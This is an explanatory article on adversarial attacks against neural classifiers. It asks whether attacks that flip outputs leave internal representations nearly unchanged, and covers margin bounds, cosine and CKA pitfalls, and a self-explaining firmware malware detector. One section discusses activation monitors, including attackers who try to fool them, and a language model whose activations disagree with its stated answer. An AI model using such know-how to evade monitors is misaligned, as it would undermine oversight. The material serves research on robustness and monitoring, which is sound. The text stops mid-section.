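# When adversarial inputs flip a classifier's output but barely change its internal representations

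## What the claim says and the terms it uses

Neural network classifiers sort inputs, such as photographs or computer files, into classes. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make the classifier get it wrong. Szegedy and colleagues described the problem more than a decade ago, and it remains unsolved. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) examined a standard image network that correctly labels 94.78% of ordinary test pictures, but 0% when an attacker can shift each pixel by about 3% of its range.

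A neural network computes thousands of intermediate numbers between its input and its answer. In *Intrinsic Explanation Stability under Adversarial Perturbations in Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (2026), Georgiades, Ioannou and colleagues described a detector of malicious firmware (the software built into a device) whose accuracy collapsed under attack while its internal concept scores stayed almost the same. They called this "a separation between representation stability and decision vulnerability". Measurements on other networks show large internal shifts under attack. Whether both findings can be right depends mostly on what "almost the same" means.

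### From input to score

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, write a classifier as a chain of layers:

$$F(x) = \mathrm{softmax}(F_n(\dots F_2(F_1(x))\dots))$$

Each layer typically multiplies the numbers it receives by a table of weights, adds constants and applies a simple nonlinear function. The resulting list of numbers is the input's *representation* at that layer. The *readout* is the last step with weights. It turns the final representation into one score per class, called a logit, usually by weighted sums alone. The softmax then converts the logits into probabilities without changing their order. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) describes the purpose of everything before the readout as producing a representation that a linear classifier can use easily.

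Suppose a hypothetical detector sorts files into malware, benign software and security tools, and its final representation has three numbers, (a, b, c). Its readout computes a score for each class, which is 2a + c for malware, a + 2b − c for benign and b + c for tool. A malicious file with the representation (3, 2, 1) then scores 7, 6 and 3, and the detector outputs "malware" with a probability of about 72%. The *logit margin* is the score of the predicted class minus the score of the runner-up, here 7 − 6 = 1. Where the margin is zero, two classes tie for the highest score, and the set of all such points is the decision boundary. To get this file classified as benign, an attacker has to overcome the margin of 1 between the malware and benign scores.

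The readout is a fixed function, so the same final representation always produces the same scores. Any attack that changes the answer must also change that representation, so the claim can only be that this change is small.

### Adversarial examples and the attack budget

An attacker starts from an input x with the correct class c* and looks for a change δ that makes the classifier assign x + δ to some other class. The size of δ must be at most ε, the *attack budget*. Carlini and Wagner list three common ways to measure size: the number of pixels changed, the Euclidean distance, and the largest change to any single pixel. Under the third measure, the attacker may change every pixel by up to ε. With a budget of 4 on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255, a pixel at 120 may end up anywhere from 116 to 124. Papers that scale brightness from 0 to 1 write the same budget as 4/255.

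Defences such as adversarial training, in which developers train a classifier on attacked images, help up to a point. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) used four image classifiers trained this way. The strongest correctly labels 79.7% of a sample of 1,000 clean images, but only 62.3% under AutoAttack, a standard battery of strong attacks, at a budget of 4/255. The 62.3% is an upper bound because, as Salvatore and colleagues point out for all such figures, an undiscovered, stronger attack could lower it.

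Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used a weighted sum to explain why small changes to an input can flip a classifier's output. If the sum runs over n inputs and the average weight has size m, an attacker who moves every input by ε in the unfavourable direction shifts the total by εmn. The shift grows with the number of inputs, even though no single input moves by more than ε. For a picture of 32 by 32 pixels and ε = 4, the shift is 4,096 times the average weight. Random noise of the same size has far less effect because the attacker chooses the sign of each change, while the positive and negative contributions of noise tend to cancel.

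### Three attacks and where they stop

An attacker with full access to the weights can compute, for every pixel, whether brightening or darkening it increases the classifier's loss (its penalty for being wrong). The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from the same paper by Goodfellow and colleagues, uses this information once and moves every pixel by the full budget in the harmful direction:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)$$

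A single gradient step is a crude attack, but it often works. In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) proved a related result for convolutional networks, the usual design for images, with random weights. Under mild conditions, one short step flips the output with a probability of at least 95%.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step many times at a smaller size. After each step, it moves any pixel outside the allowed range back to the edge of that range. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues ran PGD from many random starting points and found that the loss climbs quickly and then levels off at similar values across runs.

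The Carlini-Wagner attack reverses the priorities and searches for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong class t. It minimises

$$\|\delta\| + c \cdot \max\left(\max_{i \neq t} Z_i - Z_t,\; -\kappa\right)$$

where the Z are the logits of the altered input, c is a constant that balances the two terms, and κ sets how far the wrong class must lead.

The two iterated attacks end in different places because their objectives differ. Carlini and Wagner set κ to 0, so the second term reaches its minimum as soon as the score for class t matches the highest score among the other classes. After that, the search can only improve the objective by making the change smaller, which pulls the input back towards the original until it settles at the decision boundary. PGD's loss keeps rising as the wrong answer becomes more confident and doesn't reward smaller changes, so the attack continues well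 past the boundary until the budget or the loss surface stops it. *AttackBench*, by Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), uses this difference to divide gradient-based attacks into fixed-budget and minimum-norm families, and describes the choice as a trade-off between confident errors and small changes. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) adds that attacks such as FGSM and PGD typically use the whole budget.

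Some attacks search for the smallest input change that flips the classifier's output. When a researcher uses one of these attacks and finds that the internal representation has hardly moved, the result partly reflects the attack's stopping rule.

### Comparing two internal states

Most papers compare representations by *cosine similarity*. For two vectors u and v it is

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

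Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. It does not depend on their lengths. *Representation stability* means a high similarity between the representations of a clean input and its attacked copy. *Decision vulnerability* means that a small change to the input can change the predicted class.

The invented detector shows how the two can go together, and also how a high cosine can mislead.

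| File | Representation | Scores: malware, benign, tool | Output (margin) | Cosine with the clean malicious file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious, clean | (3, 2, 1) | 7, 6, 3 | malware (1) | 1 |
| Malicious, attack stops at the boundary | (2.7, 2.4, 1) | 6.4, 6.5, 3.4 | benign (0.1) | 0.99 |
| Malicious, attack goes well past it | (2, 3.2, 0.8) | 4.8, 7.6, 4 | benign (2.8) | 0.91 |
| A different file, benign and clean | (2, 3.5, 1) | 5, 8, 4.5 | benign (3) | 0.90 |

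In the second row, the answer has flipped, but the cosine similarity is still 0.99. In the third row, the stronger attack lowers it to 0.91, close to the 0.90 in the fourth row, which compares the malicious file with an unmodified benign one. By this measure, the stronger attack has moved the malicious file about as far as the distance between the two classes. The similarity between clean inputs of different classes is the *between-class baseline*, and a stability score means little without it.

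Similarity scores are also hard to interpret in real networks. CLIP is a model that maps pictures and captions into one shared space, where cosine similarity measures how well they match. According to Salvatore and colleagues, natural pictures typically score only about 0.3 against a vague caption that fits them, and white noise scores about 0.25 against the same captions, so a gap of about 0.05 separates a matching picture from noise.

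### Concepts, attribution maps and probes

Whole representations are hard to interpret, so researchers often track *concepts* instead. A concept is a direction or unit in a representation that they take to stand for a property of the input, such as stripes. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) finds such a direction from examples. An analyst collects photographs of striped things and random photographs, records the activations they produce at one layer, and trains a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart. The concept vector is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary. *α-TCAV* (2026) still defines concept vectors through a linear classifier of this kind.

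The analyst can use the vector to rank pictures by their cosine similarity to it, or to compute how much the score for "zebra" would rise if the representation moved a little towards stripes. Kim and colleagues point out that any random collection of images also yields a vector, so they repeat the training, typically 500 times with different random photographs, and keep a concept only if its effect on the class is consistent. Some networks, including the firmware detector, have a small built-in layer of concept units, and their concept scores are the activations of individual units.

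An *attribution map* scores each part of the input, such as each pixel, by its contribution to the prediction. The simplest version, the saliency map, uses the derivative of a class's logit with respect to each pixel. Kim and colleagues cite work by Adebayo and colleagues (2018) in which networks with randomised weights produced saliency maps similar to those of the trained network. If a map hardly responds to the weights, we may learn very little about the network from seeing a similar map before and after an attack.

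A *probe* is a small classifier, usually linear, that a researcher trains to read some property from a network's activations without altering the network. Alain and Bengio trained probes to predict an image's class from the activations of ResNet-50, an image classifier with sixteen main blocks. The probes misclassified 94% of validation images after the first block and 31% after the last, so the class becomes easier to read with depth. Researchers now also use probes on language models. *LPASS* (2025) lists uses that include studying hallucinations and reducing sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear.

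A probe and a readout can have the same mathematical form, but only the readout determines the network's answer. When a probe recovers the true class from an attacked representation, the representation contains that information in a form that a linear classifier can use, but the network's own readout may not use it.

### Four combinations

An attack either moves the internal state far or it doesn't, and the decision either flips or holds.

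| | Decision holds | Decision flips |
|---|---|---|
| **Internal state moves little** | The attack fails, or the change is harmless | The case that the claim concerns |
| **Internal state moves far** | The network processes the input differently but gives the same answer | The attacked input resembles another class internally |

The claim concerns the top right cell. Most people would expect a successful attack to fall in the bottom right, where a malicious file passes as benign because its representation has become that of a benign file. In the bottom left, the representation changes but the output does not. An attacker may want this too, for instance to spoil an explanation without changing the output.

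The border between "little" and "far" is a choice, so the same attack can fall in different rows. In the invented detector, a reader who calls anything above 0.9 stable would put both attacks in the top right cell, while a reader who checks the between-class baseline would move the stronger attack to the bottom right. The layer also matters, because a tiny change in an early layer can grow by the time it reaches the readout.

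### Why it matters, and what could settle it

People hope to catch wrong or manipulated outputs by monitoring a network's internal states. Some monitors look for unusual activations, some read off a property such as the true class, and some compare the internal states with the output. If a successful attack barely changes the representation, as in the top right cell, a monitor for unusual activations has little to detect. But the original class may still be readable from the internal states, and a monitor that reads it could detect that it disagrees with the output.

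Several kinds of evidence bear on the claim. Theory can establish how far a representation has to move before a readout's output changes. Paired measurements compare a clean input with its attacked copy, at one layer or many, to show how far the representation does move in trained networks. In readout experiments, researchers train a new probe or replace the last layer to test whether the original class survives in an attacked representation. Constructed attacks test whether someone can deliberately change the decision and leave the explanation alone, or the reverse. Experiments on language models similarly test whether a model's activations can carry one judgement while its written answer gives another. Tests of monitors come closest to the practical problem, especially when the attacker knows about the monitor and tries to fool it as well.

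## How far an internal state must move before the output flips

Like the readout, every layer in a trained classifier normally computes the same result from the same numbers. If a clean input and its attacked copy produced identical states at some layer, everything after it would match too. A flipped output therefore means that the state changed at every layer between the input and the readout.

The argument holds only if the measured state includes everything that later layers read. Many networks have skip connections, which carry numbers around a layer and add them back further on, so a researcher who records only that layer's output can miss a change that went around it. Recording only concept scores creates the same problem. If a readout uses eight concept scores and a hundred other numbers, changes in the other numbers could flip the answer while all eight scores stay the same.

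When someone reports that an attack left a network's internal state "unchanged", either they looked at only part of the state, or the whole state moved by an amount that is small by some measure. For a linear readout, simple algebra gives the smallest movement that flips the output.

### The smallest displacement that flips the answer

Let h be the final representation. A linear readout gives class i the score $w_i \cdot h + b_i$, where $w_i$ is the list of weights for that class and $b_i$ is a constant. Suppose the classifier predicts class i, whose score is ahead of class j's by m. If an attack moves the representation by Δh, the lead becomes

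$$m + (w_i - w_j)\cdot\Delta h$$

Class j overtakes only if the second term falls below −m. The dot product of two vectors can't exceed the product of their lengths, so a flip from i to j requires

$$\|\Delta h\| > \frac{m}{\|w_i - w_j\|}$$

The smallest attack moves h straight along $w_j - w_i$, because sideways movement adds distance without reducing class i's lead over class j. Bastounis, Higham and Tyukin prove a general version in *A Survey of Inevitability Results in AI Instability* that covers other ways of measuring the size of a change. They apply it to a network's input, where it is only approximate because the whole network isn't linear. It is exact for a linear readout, but classifiers that compare distances to stored examples need a different calculation.

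In the malware detector invented earlier, the clean malicious file has the representation (3, 2, 1), and its malware score is 1 higher than its benign score. The weights are (2, 0, 1) for malware and (1, 2, −1) for benign. Their difference, (1, −2, 2), has length 3. Dividing the score gap of 1 by this length shows that the attacker has to move the representation by just over 1/3, or about 9% of its length of 3.74. At the tie point, roughly (2.89, 2.22, 0.78), the representation has a cosine similarity of 0.996 with the clean one.

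The bound doesn't depend on the length of h. Suppose we add a large component to every representation in a network, and all classes weight it equally. That component cancels out of every comparison between classes, so the attacker has to move the state exactly as far as before. But the state is now much longer, so the same movement is a much smaller fraction of its length. The relative change needed to flip the output can therefore be arbitrarily small.

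The bound is only the minimum movement needed to flip the output. An attack such as PGD, which keeps perturbing the input after the output has flipped, can move the state much further. A displacement at right angles to every difference between class weights doesn't affect the decision, however large it is. The bound also applies only to the final representation. How much the earlier layers magnify a change to the input must be measured separately.

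### Many small changes in the same direction

Goodfellow and colleagues' argument about pixels works for internal features too. Suppose a final representation has 2,048 features, and an attack moves each of them by 0.01 in the harmful direction. If the weights all have size 0.05, the score shifts by

$$2048 \times 0.01 \times 0.05 \approx 1.02$$

Changing each of the 2,048 features by 0.01 in the direction that reduces the margin is enough to overturn a margin of 1, although each change would probably look negligible on its own. The total displacement is 0.01 × √2048, or about 0.45. If the features typically have values around 0.5, the representation has a length of about 23, so it moves by about 2% and its cosine similarity with the original is about 0.9998. If the signs of the changes were random, they would typically shift the score by only about 0.02.

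An attacker controls pixels, however, and can't set each feature independently. Small changes to the pixels still line up well inside the network, and one proposed explanation is that features interfere with one another.

### Features that share directions

In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues studied small networks that represent more features than they have dimensions, an arrangement known as superposition. Only as many directions can be mutually perpendicular as there are dimensions, so some features have to overlap. If feature i has direction $v_i$ (of length 1) and activation $a_i$, a projection onto feature j's direction gives

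$$v_j \cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i\,(v_j \cdot v_i)$$

The sum is interference from the other features, and it is usually small because an ordinary input activates only a few features at a time. Gorton and Lewis (2025) point out in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that networks can also learn negative constants that cancel small spurious activations. But an attacker can activate many features slightly and choose the signs so that their contributions add up. If 100 features each overlap with the target by 0.1, and the attacker activates each by 0.05, the target appears to rise by 0.5.

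Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, using inputs whose true class they could calculate. Each input contained one or more numbers per class, and the true class was the one whose numbers had the largest sum. A small linear network had to represent all the classes in a layer with fewer dimensions than classes. This setup let them derive the best possible perturbation for each pair of classes, which depends on the same difference in class weights as the margin bound.

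They then compared the perturbations predicted by this formula with those found by PGD, which doesn't use it. The cosine similarity was 0.97 with 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30 dimensions, compared with about 0 for random directions. When the layer had as many dimensions as classes, the network learned perpendicular directions. None of 1,000 attacks on it succeeded, because any perturbation that changed the prediction also changed the true class and so didn't count as an error.

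The results for image classifiers are more mixed. Stevinson and colleagues put a narrow layer just before the readout of vision transformers. For each successful attack, they checked whether the overlaps between class weights predicted which other classes' scores the attack would also raise or lower. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the correlation was 0.89 with a 2-dimensional layer, but those networks classified only 58.7% of clean images correctly. With 5 dimensions, clean accuracy was 87.4% and the correlation was 0.59. With 10 dimensions, one per class, the correlation fell to 0.16.

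A wide layer doesn't necessarily remove the effect. In networks without the extra narrow layer, the researchers increased weight decay, a standard training penalty on large weights. The representations' effective number of dimensions fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. These correlations concern the pattern of the attacks and don't measure how much of a network's vulnerability comes from interference. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not that it is necessary.

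Gorton and Lewis have evidence for a causal link in both directions between how densely a network packs features and how easily it can be attacked, but only in toy models that compressed 100 features into 20 units. When they made the features rarer in the data, the networks packed more features into each dimension and generally became easier to attack, although vulnerability dropped for a while when features settled into opposite pairs. Training the networks on attacked inputs made them pack fewer features into each dimension.

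Gorton and Lewis could not directly change the amount of superposition in ResNet18, an ordinary image classifier, so they could test only whether robust training reduces it. They also had to measure superposition indirectly, with sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that try to rebuild each state from a small number of features. The autoencoders rebuilt the states of robust classifiers more accurately, which they take as a sign of less superposition. Elhage and colleagues hesitated to say how far superposition explains adversarial examples in practice, and that caution still seems right for full-sized networks.

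The same autoencoders roughly show how an attack changes the classifier's internal state. At ResNet18's last stage, clean images activated 126 features on average. FGSM raised this to only 128, but PGD raised it to 351. By this count, the state looks almost normal after FGSM but very unusual after PGD. The PGD figure needs some caution because an autoencoder may need extra features to describe any state unlike those in its training data.

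### Why stability under noise is weak evidence

Developers sometimes test a classifier by adding random noise and checking that the answer holds. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, proved that this is a very poor way to find adversarial weaknesses. Take a point at distance ε from a flat decision boundary in n dimensions, and pick a random point within distance δ of it. The chance that the new point lies across the boundary is at most

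$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{\varepsilon^2}{\delta^2}\right)^{n/2}$$

A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 numbers. Even if random noise can move the picture ten times the distance to the nearest boundary, the formula gives about a one in ten million chance of crossing it. In so many dimensions, almost every random direction is nearly parallel to the boundary, so noise can move the picture far without bringing it much closer.

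Sutton and colleagues also tried this on trained networks. For each image, they looked for the smallest successful attack, then added random perturbations of up to 2, 5 or 10 times that size. They used a separate network for each pair of CIFAR-10 classes and two existing classifiers for ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes.

| Test pictures | CIFAR-10, two classes (median) | ImageNet, ResNet50 | ImageNet, VGG19 |
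|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable to a chosen attack | 90.0% | 94.2% | 97.1% |
| Of those, flipped by any of 2,000 noise samples, up to 2 times the attack's size | 0.2% | not tested | not tested |
| Up to 5 times | 2.6% | not tested | not tested |
| Up to 10 times | 40.6% | 2.5% | 1.4% |

By the formula, a flat boundary at the measured distance would produce flips in at most about 0.02% of pictures with 2,000 samples, far below the 40.6%. Either the boundaries of these networks curve considerably at that distance, or the attacks often missed a nearer crossing point. The broad contrast between noise and attacks still holds, especially on ImageNet, where noise ten times larger than a successful attack changed almost none of the answers.

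The theory has an exception when there is no gap between the two classes. Many points then lie so close to the boundary that the chance of a random flip stays above zero however many dimensions there are. Sutton and colleagues conclude that random testing misses the vulnerability because of the gap between classes. They also trained CIFAR-10 networks on noisy pictures, which greatly reduced accuracy and did little to make the networks less susceptible to attack.

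Sutton and colleagues added noise only to inputs, but the theorem holds for any point near a flat boundary, and a linear readout's boundary between two classes is exactly flat. For a final representation with 2,048 features, random noise ten times as large as the distance to the boundary would cross it less than twice in 100,000 tries. The size of a displacement alone is therefore a poor guide to its effect on the output, because a network can be very stable under random changes to its internal state and still flip under a much smaller change toward the boundary.

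### Reading a cosine score

For two vectors of equal length, cosine similarity converts directly into relative distance:

$$\frac{\|u - v\|}{\|u\|} = \sqrt{2 - 2\cos(u, v)}$$

A cosine of 0.999 corresponds to a displacement of about 4% of the vector's length, 0.99 to 14%, 0.95 to 32% and 0.9 to 45%. A high cosine can therefore make a displacement seem smaller than it is. A displacement of only 9% was enough to flip the malware detector's output. Cosine also ignores length, so an attack that doubled every number in a state would still score 1.

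In an example constructed to make the problem obvious, a network has two classes, A and B. Its readout uses the second number of the internal state as the score for A and the third as the score for B. An attack moves a clean A input's state from (10, 1, 0) to (10, 0, 1). The score for A falls from 1 to 0 and the score for B rises from 0 to 1, so the output flips to B, but the cosine similarity between the two states is 100/101, or about 0.990.

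The cosine similarity of 0.990 is high only because both states share the 10. Suppose a clean B input also has the state (10, 0, 1). Its cosine similarity to the clean A input is then 0.990 too, so the between-class baseline is 0.990, and the attacked state is the same as a B input's. If we drop the 10 and compare only the numbers that the readout uses, (1, 0) and (0, 1), the cosine similarity is 0.

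Shared components like this arise easily. Many networks replace negative activations with zero, so no two of their states can point in opposite directions. Two unrelated long vectors with entries spread evenly between 0 and 1 have a cosine similarity of about 0.75.

One remedy is centring, or subtracting each feature's average over a set of inputs. *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (Davari, Horoi and colleagues, 2022) describes this as standard practice when comparing representations. In the example, if A and B are equally common, the average state is (10, 0.5, 0.5). After subtraction, the two states point in opposite directions, so their cosine similarity is −1. The score depends on which inputs are averaged. With ten equally common classes built the same way, it would be −0.11. The average therefore has to come from a fixed, varied set of clean inputs, and two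 centred scores are comparable only if they use the same set.

A between-class baseline is easy to compute and does not require choosing an origin. The researcher averages the similarity between pairs of clean inputs, one from the original class and one from the class that the attack produced. The average for pairs within the original class is also useful. If the attacked copy is as similar to its original as two ordinary members of the class are to each other, the attack has moved the state no further than normal variation does. If it is only as similar as a member of the other class, the state has moved too far to be called stable.

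### Displacement along a class direction

Even a good baseline treats all directions alike, and the readout doesn't. A more direct measure is the part of the displacement that lies along $w_i - w_j$. Multiplied by the length of $w_i - w_j$, it gives exactly the change in the lead of class i over class j. Dividing it by the same quantity for a clean input of the other class shows how much of the distance between the two inputs the attack has covered. The malware detector gives these results:

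| State compared with the clean malicious file | Cosine similarity | Malware score minus benign score | Distance covered along the class direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack stops at the boundary | 0.99 | −0.1 | 28% |
| Attack goes well past it | 0.91 | −2.8 | 95% |
| A different file, benign and clean | 0.90 | −3 | 100% |

The boundary is a quarter of the way from the malicious file to the benign one, because the malicious label leads by 1 for the first file and the benign label leads by 3 for the second. An attack that stops just past the boundary therefore leaves the state closer to its original than to the benign file. In the three-number example, the attack covers 100% of the distance, yet the cosine is still 0.990. A cosine of 0.99 alone can't show whether the state moved just past the boundary or all the way to the benign file.

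### Centred kernel alignment

Some researchers compare whole sets of representations instead of individual pairs. The usual tool is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues introduced for this purpose in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019). The researcher runs the same inputs through two networks, or two layers, and centres the features. For each network, they then make a table of the dot products between every pair of inputs, K for one network and L for the other. Linear CKA is the cosine similarity of the two tables, treated as long lists of numbers:

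$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\langle K, L\rangle}{\|K\|\,\|L\|}$$

The score runs from 0 to 1, and *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) notes that rescaling all the activations doesn't change it. Rotating the states or reordering the features doesn't change it either, which helps when comparing separately trained networks, since feature 17 in one has no particular relation to feature 17 in the other.

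The same property is a serious problem when CKA is used to study an attack on a single network. Suppose half the inputs belong to class A and have the state (10, 1, 0), half belong to class B and have the state (10, 0, 1), and the network classifies them all correctly. An attack then gives every A input the B state and every B input the A state. Every decision is now wrong, because the readout's weights have not changed. But the dot product between any two inputs' states is the same as before, so CKA, which depends on those dot products and not on the readout, is exactly 1.

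CKA also needs a lot of data. In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024), most versions of the measure gave stable scores only with about 10,000 images, and one needed 30,000. A score from a few hundred adversarial inputs may partly reflect which inputs the researcher picked.

In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) tested whether CKA tracks changes in what a representation can do. They used BERT, an early language model, and deleted the directions in which its final-layer states vary, one after another, starting with the directions in which they vary least. After each deletion, they measured how well a probe could still tell positive from negative film reviews. As a baseline, they used the difference between networks with the same design but different random starting weights.

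CKA exceeded that baseline only after 97% of the directions had been deleted. By then, the probe's accuracy had fallen from 80% to 63% (chance is 50%). This happens because CKA depends on squared variation, so the few directions with the most variation dominate the score. An attack that moves states along a direction with little natural variation could therefore flip many answers while barely changing the score.

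Ding and colleagues got better results from the orthogonal Procrustes distance, which rotates one set of states to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining gap. It exceeded its baseline once they had deleted about 85% of the directions, when the probe's accuracy was 70%. But it would also miss the swapped classes, because a swap is one of the transformations it undoes. On the task closest to adversarial attack, predicting how accurate image networks would be on corrupted pictures, both measures had almost no rank correlation with the differences in accuracy (0.06 for Procrustes and 0.04 for CKA).

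CKA can also exaggerate how much internal states have changed. Davari and colleagues proved that moving one state in a large set very far away typically brings CKA between the original and altered sets close to zero, even if the other states stay the same. They also considered two classes separated by a flat boundary. Sliding one whole class along the boundary can lower CKA sharply, even though the same linear classifier still separates the classes with the same margins. A low score after an attack may therefore come from a few extreme inputs, or from movement that doesn't affect the readout.

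Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024) built *ReSi*, a benchmark of 24 similarity measures, and they stress that there is no general ground truth for how similar two representations are. One of its six tests is whether a measure separates models trained on correct labels from models trained on random ones. All six compare different models or different layers, and none compares clean inputs with attacked copies in the same network. For that comparison, displacement along a class direction has a clear advantage because its effect on the decision can be calculated, though the calculation is exact only at the final representation. At earlier layers, a researcher has to replace the fixed class weights with gradients, which describe the effect of small movements from one particular state and can mislead about larger ones.

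## Measurements in models built to show their concepts

The calculation for a linear readout applies almost unchanged to networks that compute their output from a small set of concept scores. Researchers build these networks so that people can check the reasons for a decision. The firmware detector behind the claim is one such network. Other researchers have attacked similar designs and found that the concept scores can change a lot.

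### How a self-explaining network works

David Alvarez-Melis and Tommi Jaakkola introduced this design in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (2018). For an input x, the network computes a list of concept scores c(x). It also computes relevance weights θ(x), which set how much each concept counts for or against each class. The class scores are

$$f(x) = \theta(x)\,c(x)$$

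With three classes and eight concepts, θ(x) is a table of 24 numbers. To get the score for malware, the network multiplies each concept score by its malware weight and adds up the eight products. These products also serve as the explanation, so the explanation always adds up exactly to the score. Unlike an ordinary readout, which uses the same weights for every input, a self-explaining network computes new weights each time.

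An explanation is of little use if it changes completely between two nearly identical inputs, so the original design includes a training penalty that discourages θ from changing quickly around an input. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola searched for nearby inputs whose explanations differed as much as possible, and their networks' explanations were consistently more stable than those from the other methods they tested.

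### The firmware experiment

Georgiades and colleagues used a public set of 38,887 firmware files, of which 38,073 (97.91%) are benign, 711 are malware and 103 are "hackware", meaning security tools that antivirus software may flag. They turned the first 1,024 bytes of each file into a 32 by 32 greyscale image, with each byte setting the brightness of one pixel from 0 to 255. They trained a small self-explaining network with eight concepts on three quarters of the files and tested it on the rest.

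They trained the model only to predict the correct class, and only on clean files. They switched off the stability penalty, so the penalty can't explain the stable relevance weights they found later. Nothing in the training tied the eight concepts to properties a person could name.

The attacks were FGSM, PGD and MI-FGSM, a relative of PGD that carries momentum over from earlier steps. The largest budget was 4, or about 1.6% of the brightness range, and the two iterated attacks took ten steps each. The detector was right on 99.38% of the clean test files. At the largest budget, it did much worse, but the average cosine similarity between clean and attacked internal states stayed high:

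| Attack | Accuracy | Concept cosine | Relevance cosine | Explanation cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 10.4% | 0.986 | 0.993 | 0.973 |
| PGD | 3.1% | 0.978 | 0.992 | 0.957 |
| MI-FGSM | 3.1% | 0.976 | 0.992 | 0.953 |

Logit margins stayed fairly low after FGSM, but PGD and MI-FGSM produced confident wrong answers. These confident errors rule out one explanation for the high cosine similarities, that the attacks stopped as soon as they crossed the decision boundary. Georgiades and colleagues show the margins only in a graph.

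They also tested whether the concepts affect the output. For each file, they ranked the concepts by how much each contributed to the class score. Deleting the top concept reduced accuracy on clean files to 7.9%, and deleting the top two reduced it to 2.3%. Deleting the lowest-ranked concept left accuracy at 98.3%, and a network with only the top concept reached 98.2%.

### What the accuracy figures count

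These numbers are hard to interpret because most of the files are benign. A program that labelled every file benign would be right about 97.9% of the time. The trained detector is only 1.5 percentage points more accurate, and deleting even the least important concept removes about three quarters of that advantage. The test shows that most benign verdicts depend on one or two concepts, but it gives much weaker evidence that the concepts distinguish malware from benign files.

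The imbalance also affects the attack results. With accuracy at 3.1%, the detector classified at most about 3% of the benign files correctly, so nearly all of the flips are false alarms, in which the attack made a harmless file look like malware or hackware. The test set contains only about 178 malware files and 26 hackware files, so the average cosines are very weak evidence about malware that escapes detection. Georgiades and colleagues report that the attacks disproportionately affect the two rare classes, but they give no figures and don't break down concept stability by class.

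However, the classifier got so few inputs right under PGD and MI-FGSM that the average cosines for these two methods come almost entirely from successful attacks.

### Where the flips come from

Georgiades and colleagues conclude that the attacks "primarily affect the decision aggregation mechanism rather than corrupting the learned concept space". The aggregation mechanism is the step that multiplies c by θ and adds up the products. An attack on the input can't change that step or the network's parameters. Since c and θ fully determine the scores, every flip must come from a change in one or both of them, and these are the changes that the cosines measured.

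The changes weren't tiny. For vectors of equal length, a concept cosine of 0.976 corresponds to a displacement of about 22% of the vector's length, and a relevance cosine of 0.992 to about 13%. Deleting the top concept entirely reduced accuracy less than the roughly 21% displacement under PGD did.

A classifier's output can flip without any change in the relevance weights. Suppose a network has two concepts and two classes, A and B, with weights θ_A = (1, 0.1) and θ_B = (1, −0.1). An attack that moves the concept scores from (10, 1) to (10, −1) flips the output from A to B.

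| | Concept scores | Score for A | Score for B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | (10, 1) | 10.1 | 9.9 | A |
| Attacked | (10, −1) | 9.9 | 10.1 | B |

The output flips even though θ is unchanged and the concept cosine is 0.980, slightly above the MI-FGSM value. A large component that both classes weight equally keeps the cosine high, as in the earlier three-number example.

The explanation looks even more stable. The products for class A go from (10, 0.1) to (10, −0.1), and the cosine similarity between the two is 0.9998. An analyst who asks why the model now answers B sees the products (10, 0.1), the same list that explained answer A before the attack.

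Georgiades and colleagues don't report a between-class baseline for the firmware detector, and the confident errors under PGD make this omission more serious. If the concept cosine between benign and malware files is typically 0.98, an attacked benign file has simply acquired the concepts of malware. If it is typically 0.5, the network separates the classes by a small movement in an unusual direction, which would be a much more interesting result.

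The same recorded activations could also show how much of each flip comes from the concepts and how much from the relevance weights. Write Δc and Δθ for the changes under attack and c′ for the attacked concept scores. The lead of class A over class B then changes by

$$(\theta_A - \theta_B)\cdot\Delta c \;+\; (\Delta\theta_A - \Delta\theta_B)\cdot c'$$

The first term is the effect of the change in concepts under the old weights, and the second is the effect of the change in weights on the new concepts. If the second term were much larger, there would be good reason to attribute the change in scores more to the weights than to the concepts. Without that calculation, the experiment supports only the weaker claim that the scores are very sensitive to modest changes in c and θ.

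As a control, Georgiades and colleagues trained an ordinary convolutional network of almost exactly the same size and compared its internal features before and after attack. Under FGSM, its accuracy was 64.8% and its feature cosine was 0.9897. Under PGD, its accuracy was only 46.0%, but the cosine was slightly higher, at 0.9901. They rightly take this as evidence that high stability isn't specific to self-explaining networks. The control also gives another reason for caution about the cosines, since it shows that the average cosine can rise while many more decisions flip.

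The apparent stability depends on where someone measures it, too. To compare their explanations with ordinary attribution maps, Georgiades and colleagues projected the concept contributions back onto the 1,024 input bytes:

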